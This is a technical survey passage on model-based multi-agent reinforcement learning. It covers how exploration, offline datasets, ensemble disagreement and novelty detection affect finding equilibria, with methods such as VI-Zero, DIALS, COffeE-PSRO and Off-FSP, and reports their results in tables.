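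Ross and Bagnell tested the iterative method on a simulated helicopter, with three kinds of exploratory data for each task. On the hovering task, the iterative method eventually worked well with all three, while fitting the model once worked well with only one. An earlier iterative method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to a lack of exploration. They recommend keeping an even balance between exploratory and other data throughout, since a model of limited capacity may fit exploratory data poorly if they make up only a small share of the total.

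Their guarantee does not extend directly to equilibria. It could apply to each best-response problem within PSRO, where the co-players' strategies stay fixed while one player learns. But the exploratory data would have to cover a good response to those strategies, which change every round. Like their method, Dyna-PSRO collects data from the current strategies over many rounds, but it does not draw half of its data from a fixed exploratory distribution.

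### Exploring for every possible target

Reward-free exploration avoids the circularity by gathering data before anyone specifies a goal. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for a single agent. The agent first explores without seeing any rewards, then receives a reward function and has to find a good strategy from the recorded data alone. Almost any strategy could be the best one for some reward function, so the data have to cover them all.

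One algorithm takes each state and step in turn and rewards the agent only for reaching that state at that step. An ordinary learning algorithm then finds strategies that get there. Once this has been done for every state and step, the agent gathers data by repeatedly picking one of these strategies at random and trying random actions at the state it was meant to reach. The algorithm ignores states that even the best strategy has only a tiny probability of reaching, because they hardly affect any agent's payoff.

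For all other states, Jin and colleagues prove that the density ratio is at most 2SAH for every strategy, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps, the ratio is at most 10,000. They also prove that learning for every reward function takes about S times as much data as learning for one known in advance, or about 100 times as much in this example.

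In a game, one player may be unable to reach a state without the others' help. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem with VI-Zero, an algorithm that controls both players during exploration. VI-Zero gives each joint action a bonus that shrinks as examples of that action accumulate, and plans the sequence of joint actions with the largest expected total bonus. In the apple-tree game, it would soon make both pickers wait, because that joint action would still have the largest bonus. After exploration, any standard solver can compute an equilibrium of the learned model.

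For a two-player zero-sum game, VI-Zero needs on the order of H⁴SAB/ε² episodes to reduce the regret to ε, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players. This holds for every reward function on a list fixed in advance, and the length of the list adds only a logarithmic factor. An algorithm by Liu and colleagues that uses the rewards while exploring needs H³SAB/ε² episodes, but must be rerun for each new reward function.

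They also prove that the factor AB is unavoidable for reward-free exploration. Some methods with access to the rewards need a factor of only A + B, although the one they cite depends much more heavily on the length of the game. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2020) similarly concludes that a model-based approach handles many reward functions easily but can hardly achieve the A + B rate.

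With more players, the number of episodes in Liu and colleagues' bound grows with the product of all the players' action counts, as does the number of pairs in uniform coverage. The approach also requires control of every player, so it suits a researcher with a simulator but not someone who can only play against strangers.

Changing strategy after every episode can be impractical, for instance when many machines collect data in parallel. To avoid this, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024) presents an algorithm that explores in two stages, one crude and one fine, and changes the players' strategies only a few times. The final model can also be used to compute a near-equilibrium for any reward function.

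### Retraining as the other agents learn

When many agents are learning at once, no dataset stays representative for long. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (Suau, He et al., 2022) studies how often a model needs new data in this situation. In one task, each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction of a large network. Simulating the whole network is slow, so each agent trains in a simulator of its own junction, and a learned predictor estimates when cars will arrive from elsewhere.

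Vehicle arrivals at an intersection depend on how the neighbouring agents set their traffic lights, so a model trained to predict those arrivals becomes outdated as the agents learn. The DIALS method periodically runs the agents' current strategies in the full simulator and retrains the predictors on the resulting data.

An outdated predictor can still lead to the right strategy. Suau and colleagues use the simulation lemma to show that if the old and new predictions differ by at most ξ on average and rewards are at most 1, then with h steps left the values differ by at most ξ × h(h + 1)/2. With 20 steps left and ξ = 0.001, that is 0.21. If the best action's value always exceeds the others' by more than twice this amount, or 0.42, both predictors give the same best strategy.

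The experiments tested retraining intervals from 100,000 steps to 4 million, the length of the whole training run, with 25 agents in each of two tasks. In the traffic task, agents did worse unless the predictors were retrained at least every million steps. In the warehouse task, where robots collect items, predictors trained only once at the start were very inaccurate by the end, yet the robots did as well as those whose predictors were retrained every 500,000 or one million steps. Retraining every 100,000 steps made the robots perform worse.

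Suau and colleagues suggest that frequently updating the predictor makes agents adapt to their neighbours' temporary mistakes, while keeping it fixed gives them a stable problem to learn from. They say this explanation needs more theoretical work. Agents with untrained predictors performed poorly in both tasks, so accuracy did matter to some extent.

Training 100 traffic agents with this method took less than six hours, compared with more than ten days in the full simulator. But the method requires an accurate simulator of each local area and knowledge of how the rest of the system affects that area. It also does not guarantee that the agents reach an equilibrium.

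### Guarantees and costs

Reward-free exploration is the safest choice when the game is small and the researcher controls all the players. In a larger game, alternating between search and data collection is more practical, with some deliberate exploration to find deviations that the planner would otherwise not find.

| Method | Guarantee | Main requirements and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-PSRO | The solution's play eventually matches the equilibrium, given exact responses, an exact payoff table and a unique equilibrium | All players' observations; a payoff table that grows exponentially with the number of players; expensive planning |
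| Joint Experience Best Response | The conservative version does no worse than the current solution against the same co-players | New data each round; exploration or occasional separate training for accuracy |
| Iterative data collection (Ross and Bagnell) | A strategy close to any good one that the exploratory data cover well, if a model fits all the data | Good exploratory data; a new plan each round; proved for a single agent |
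| VI-Zero | A near-equilibrium for each reward function on a fixed list | Control of every player; data in proportion to the number of joint actions |
| DIALS | The same best strategy as with an up-to-date predictor, if predictions have changed little and the best action is far enough ahead | Local simulators, some runs of the full simulator, and a large amount of memory |

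## What can be done when no new data can be collected?

Sometimes no data can be collected beyond the existing recordings. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wildlife protection, where learning by trial and error could endanger patrols or animals. A planner then has to find a good strategy from a fixed dataset, and most methods keep that strategy close to what the recordings support.

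### Refuting an equilibrium is easier than confirming one

A single profitable deviation shows that a profile is not an equilibrium, and a dataset may well contain one, but confirming an equilibrium requires the payoffs of all deviations. In the bargaining game that Nguyen and Wellman study, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items until one of them accepts. A pool with two items of each of three types can be divided in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, so a player who makes five proposals can choose among 27⁵, or about 14 million, sequences. The largest dataset in their experiments has 2,000 games, so an environment model can estimate the payoffs of the remaining deviations only by generalising.

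Among profiles that look close to equilibrium in the model, Nguyen and Wellman therefore prefer those more likely to have low regret in the real game. Suppose that, on the model's best estimate, nobody gains by deviating from either of two profiles. The data contain most of the plausible deviations from the first, so the largest gain from deviating is between 0 and 0.5. They contain few deviations from the second, so the largest gain could be anything from 0 to 3. The first profile is the better choice, even though the data don't confirm that either is an equilibrium.

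### How COffeE-PSRO works

COffeE-PSRO (Conservative Offline Exploration in PSRO) applies this idea to PSRO, which repeatedly trains responses to the current solution and adds them to a payoff table. COffeE-PSRO uses a learned model in place of the real game throughout.

The method first trains an ensemble, which is a group of models fitted to the same data. Nguyen and Wellman use four. COffeE-PSRO simulates play with the models' average prediction and treats disagreement between them as a sign of missing data. It measures disagreement as

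ρ(s, a) = max over models j, k of the sum over players i of |rᵢʲ(s, a) − rᵢᵏ(s, a)|

where rᵢʲ is model j's prediction of player i's reward. If the models predict rewards of (3, 5), (4, 5), (3, 4) and (6, 2) for the two players, the first and last models differ most, and ρ is 3 + 3 = 6. The single-agent method that inspired this measure used disagreement about the next state, but Nguyen and Wellman got better results with rewards.

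When it trains a response, COffeE-PSRO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised payoff = expected sum over steps of (average predicted reward − λ × ρ)

With λ = 4, a deal with a predicted reward of 6 and a disagreement of 0.2 counts as 5.2, while one with a predicted reward of 8 and a disagreement of 1 counts as only 4.

This penalty applies only to situations that arise against the co-player's current strategy. An equilibrium also depends on what the co-player could gain by deviating, so the method adds a second term. In a fraction α of training episodes, the co-player acts at random, and the learner ignores rewards and tries only to keep disagreement low:

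objective = (1 − α) × penalised payoff − α × λ × expected total ρ against a random co-player

This favours strategies whose consequences the models predict similarly even when the co-player acts unusually. COffeE-PSRO reduces α to zero over the first ten of its 40 rounds. A random co-player is a crude substitute for all possible deviations, especially long ones.

The last component is the solver for the payoff table. A common choice is replicator dynamics, which repeatedly raises the probability of policies that do better than the current mixture. Nguyen and Wellman's version, Robust Replicator Dynamics (R2D), uses the lowest and highest payoffs that the four models predict to search for a mixture with low worst-case regret.

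Suppose that policy A is worth between 5 and 6 against the co-player's current mixture, and policy B between 3 and 9. A planner that maximises its guaranteed payoff would choose A. But a player who chooses A could miss out on up to 9 − 5 = 4, while one who chooses B could miss out on at most 6 − 3 = 3, so R2D favours B. R2D's form of caution can therefore conflict with the penalty during training, which discourages uncertain policies like B. Neither R2D nor ordinary replicator dynamics is guaranteed to converge.

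### Results in the bargaining game

Each pool contained five to seven items of three types, and both players got nothing if they failed to agree within ten turns. The rules for generating pools and valuations imply that a whole pool is worth roughly 17 points to a player on average. The data came either from random play or from a mixture of five equilibria that ordinary PSRO had found with access to the real game.

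The table shows the summed regret, averaged over ten trials with new datasets. All methods used R2D to choose the final solution but differed in the solver that guided their search. "Plain model" is Li and colleagues' method of solving the learned game without a penalty.

| Recorded games | COffeE-PSRO with R2D | Plain model with R2D | Plain model, ordinary solver | Plain model mixed with imitation, ordinary solver |
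|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 equilibrium | 1.96 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 500 random | 3.98 | 4.90 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 1,000 equilibrium | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 random | 2.12 | 3.25 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000 equilibrium | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.82 |
| 2,000 random | 1.40 | 1.93 | 2.79 | 2.65 |

A regret of 0.64 is about 0.3 per player, or 2% of the average value of a pool. Random data gave worse results at every size, probably in part because random players seldom agree. A player who chooses uniformly between accepting and 27 possible offers accepts once in 28 turns on average. With nine chances to accept, about 72% of games would end without a deal and provide no data on what deals are worth.

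COffeE-PSRO did not always perform best. With 1,000 equilibrium games, the plain model had lower regret. With 500 random games, mixing in imitation did slightly better, though the difference was well within the variation between trials. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that one cannot tell from so little data where caution is useful. With 2,000 equilibrium games, COffeE-PSRO's lead over the plain model with R2D was not statistically significant (P = 0.28). Its advantage over the plain model was clearest on random data.

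Much of COffeE-PSRO's success on the largest datasets comes from R2D. With 2,000 games, its penalties with the ordinary solver gave a regret of 1.30 on equilibrium data and 2.42 on random data, both worse than the plain model with R2D. With 500 games the order reversed, so the penalties seem to matter more when data are scarce.

All these regrets are estimates. Nguyen and Wellman trained best responses in the real game and measured how much a player could gain by switching to one of the resulting policies, so the estimates exclude any better deviation that training missed.

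### Moderate caution worked best

Nguyen and Wellman tried nine combinations of λ and α on datasets of 1,000 random games. With R2D, the regrets were:

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 2.89 | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| λ = 4 | 2.49 | 2.12 | 2.87 |
| λ = 6 | 3.43 | 3.75 | 3.64 |

With λ = 6, regret was higher than the plain model's 3.25 for every value of α. Stronger penalties went with more accurate payoff estimates for the policies the search found, but the environment model was no better in these runs. The search stayed with policies that the model could evaluate well and missed other good ones. For instance, a bargainer who accepts every first offer is easy to predict, but a co-player could exploit this by offering almost nothing.

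Nguyen and Wellman chose the best combination of λ and α by measuring regret in the real game, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do. They also used half of the trials behind the figure of 2.12 to select this combination, which makes that result look slightly better than it should. The same combination worked on most of the other datasets, but they do not know whether it would suit other games.

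### Mixing in an imitation policy

Li and colleagues proposed mixing model-based play with imitation, which is a simpler way to stay near the data, but they chose the weight on the imitation policy by testing in the real game.

Nguyen and Wellman fixed this weight after tests on 1,000 random games, in which a small amount of imitation helped. With R2D, a weight of 0.2 lowered regret from 3.25 to 2.70, while a weight of 0.8 raised it to 6.70. But on equilibrium data, mixing did worse than the other methods at every dataset size.

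Their explanation is that a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium. Suppose half the recorded pairs in Bach or Stravinsky play the Bach equilibrium and half play the Stravinsky one. Each player's clone then chooses each concert half the time, so the two clones often end up at different concerts. Their summed regret is 0.5, although every recorded pair had zero regret. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, where players can combine strategies from different equilibria without loss. Li and colleagues' two-player poker experiments therefore could not reveal the problem.

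The fixed weight also contributed to the poor results, because Li and colleagues' procedure could have chosen a weight of zero. But Freihaut and colleagues showed that even data from a single equilibrium may not be enough for a clone, using threats that nobody has to carry out.

### Reweighting recordings to imitate new opponents

Chen and colleagues' method, Off-FSP, learns no environment model. It adapts fictitious self-play, in which each player repeatedly learns a best response to the average of its opponents' past strategies. Since no new games are possible, Off-FSP uses importance weights to make the recordings resemble games against the current opponent. The weight on a recorded transition is

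the product, over the opponent's actions up to that point, of (probability under the new opponent) / (probability under the recorded opponent)

The probabilities of the player's own choices and of chance events cancel out of the weights, because only the opponent's strategy changes. Off-FSP estimates the recorded opponent's probabilities from the data. It then draws training examples in proportion to their weights, which makes training more stable than multiplying the loss by the weights.

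Suppose both recorded players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. A clone copies these frequencies and loses to paper on average. A single-agent method learns to play paper every time, which loses to scissors. Off-FSP can give weight only to games in which the opponent chose paper, and learn from them to play scissors. By repeating this against the average of past strategies, it approaches the equilibrium of playing each action a third of the time.

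Off-FSP also needs a safeguard against overestimating actions that are rarely recorded. Chen and colleagues gave one player in rock-paper-scissors an extra action, Rock2, that works exactly like rock but appears in the data only against scissors, where it wins. A learner without the safeguard always chose Rock2, even though paper beats it. Off-FSP avoided this mistake when it learned its responses with conservative Q-learning, a single-agent method that lowers the estimated value of actions with little support in the data.

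Off-FSP usually had the lowest regret in tests on two poker games and a board game, with 10,000 recorded games per dataset. Cloning was about as good on purely expert data. Li and colleagues' method did badly in most cases, but Chen and colleagues tested it without imitation because, they argued, choosing the weight requires the real game. The comparison is therefore fair for purely offline methods, but it does not test Li and colleagues' full method.

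Chen and colleagues also trained a robot arm to stop people from throwing a ball into any of three baskets. They trained it on 50 expert recordings and 150 poor ones. In the test, people made 20 throws at each basket.

| Method | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all recordings | 55% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| Cloning only successful blocks | 45% | 50% | 65% | 53% |
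| Conservative Q-learning alone | 40% | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Off-FSP | 80% | 75% | 90% | 82% |

Off-FSP blocked 49 of 60 throws, while conservative Q-learning alone blocked 41. Most of the difference comes from the first basket, where Off-FSP blocked 16 of 20 throws and conservative Q-learning blocked 8. In the recordings, 28% of throws missed all the baskets. Off-FSP's imagined thrower missed only 4% of the time, so the robot trained against a harder opponent than the one in its data.

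The weights limit how much that opponent can differ from the recorded players, because few recordings will match one who plays very differently. Off-FSP also cannot imitate an action that never appears in the data, whereas an environment model would at least predict its outcome, though perhaps wrongly.

### Detecting unfamiliar states during planning

A planner can also check whether the states it imagines look like the training data. Jing and Boularias (2025) do this in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. They train it on the same images as the environment model, so it should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The planner compares sequences of actions by

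total cost = distance of the final predicted state from the goal + w × the sum of reconstruction errors along the way

In simulated robot tasks, the penalty brought the final arrangement of objects closer to the goal. The average distance fell from 0.391 to 0.362 for a pile of particles, from 1.394 to 1.014 for a rope and from 9.228 to 5.372 for a cloth. But each average covers only five scenes, and the lower figures come from the best of four penalty weights for each task. For the particles, a weight of 0.125 gave a worse result than no penalty. Jing and Boularias suspect that weighting novelty too heavily leaves the goal with too little influence.

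These tasks have no co-players. In a game, the planner would also have to check states that co-players could reach by deviating, as COffeE-PSRO does with its second term. Another weakness is that the detector receives only the predicted state, not the action that led there. If a model wrongly predicts that two cars can cross a one-lane bridge at the same time, the predicted state shows both cars safely on the far side and may look familiar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, describes autoencoders that receive whole transitions instead. It also warns that powerful autoencoders can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, in which case a low error is weak evidence that an input is familiar.

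### What each method needs from the data

| Method | What the recordings need to contain | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| COffeE-PSRO | Enough play near a good profile and its deviations for agreement between models to be informative | Suitable values of λ and α |
| Mixing with imitation | Good play, preferably from a single equilibrium unless the game is two-player zero-sum | A suitable weight on the clone |
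| Off-FSP | Every action that a strong opponent would use, in enough combinations | A zero-sum game and estimates of the recorded players' action probabilities |
| Novelty detection | Familiar states along some route to the goal | A suitable weight on novelty |

All of these methods still need coverage. Pessimism can make unilateral coverage sufficient in theory, but COffeE-PSRO has no such guarantee and only approximates uncertainty.

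Another obstacle for the first and third methods is that they use private information, which recordings of strangers may not contain. COffeE-PSRO's bargaining model includes both players' valuations in the state, and Off-FSP's weights depend on what the opponent knew when it acted, such as its cards in poker.

### When all the models make the same wrong guess

Comparing the models' predictions reveals missing data only if the models generalize differently where data is missing. If all four learn the additive rule that gave the wrong answer for the matrix game's missing payoff, ρ is zero and COffeE-PSRO applies no penalty.

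More data can even make the models' predictions agree more closely on a wrong answer. As the models are trained on more random games of Kuhn poker, with the cards left out of the data, their estimates of the probability of a King converge on a value that is wrong at equilibrium.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formula for this effect in groups of automated judges, and the same arithmetic applies to models. Suppose that four models have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of r between any two of them. Then:

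expected disagreement (variance around their average) = ¾ × (1 − r)

expected squared error of their average = (1 + 3r) / 4

If r rises from 0 to 0.9, disagreement falls from 0.75 to 0.075, while the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.925. The models' own predictions cannot reveal a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions.

Models with common parts are especially likely to share errors. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published model of a walking robot whose five ensemble members share 89% of their parameters. Disagreement between the members ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but was much smaller than the errors. Even for a single step, the average error was 8.3 times the average disagreement. Training five separate models reduced the problem but did not remove it. COffeE-PSRO's models have separate networks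 for states and rewards, but they share the network that predicts observations and legal actions, so ρ cannot reveal errors in those predictions.

If the disagreement were too small by a constant factor, a larger λ could correct for it. In Singh's test, however, the factor needed grew from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps. One reason was that the published method fed the average prediction back to every member, so their separate errors could not accumulate. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, still far below the 68% expected of a well-calibrated estimate. COffeE-PSRO also continues from an average prediction and may have the same weakness, although Nguyen and Wellman found that ρ was higher when payoff estimates were less accurate.

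Evidence on model disagreement further outside the training data is mixed. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement between five models of a simulated running robot had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their errors when the robot acted much as it did in training. When it acted randomly, the correlation was only 0.027. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results for two simulated robots, where disagreement was 4 and 13 times higher on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones.

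These findings are compatible, because disagreement may be high on average outside the data without showing which unfamiliar situations have the largest errors. A planner needs to know this to choose between two deviations that the data covers poorly.

Other detectors can help, but they have to be tested on the model in question. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) found that ensembles often classified unfamiliar actions as familiar, and that a detector based on reconstruction error did better. Vakalis combined disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. The combination ranked errors better than disagreement alone for the models Vakalis developed it on, but slightly worse for two other kinds of model.

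Held-out recordings can show whether disagreement is too small on average. Singh used them to fit a separate multiplier for each prediction length, but the multipliers gave well-calibrated estimates in only 72 of 180 cases on episodes the models had not seen. Held-out recordings also come from the same behavioural strategy as the training data, so they cannot show how large the errors are for deviations the recorded players never tried.
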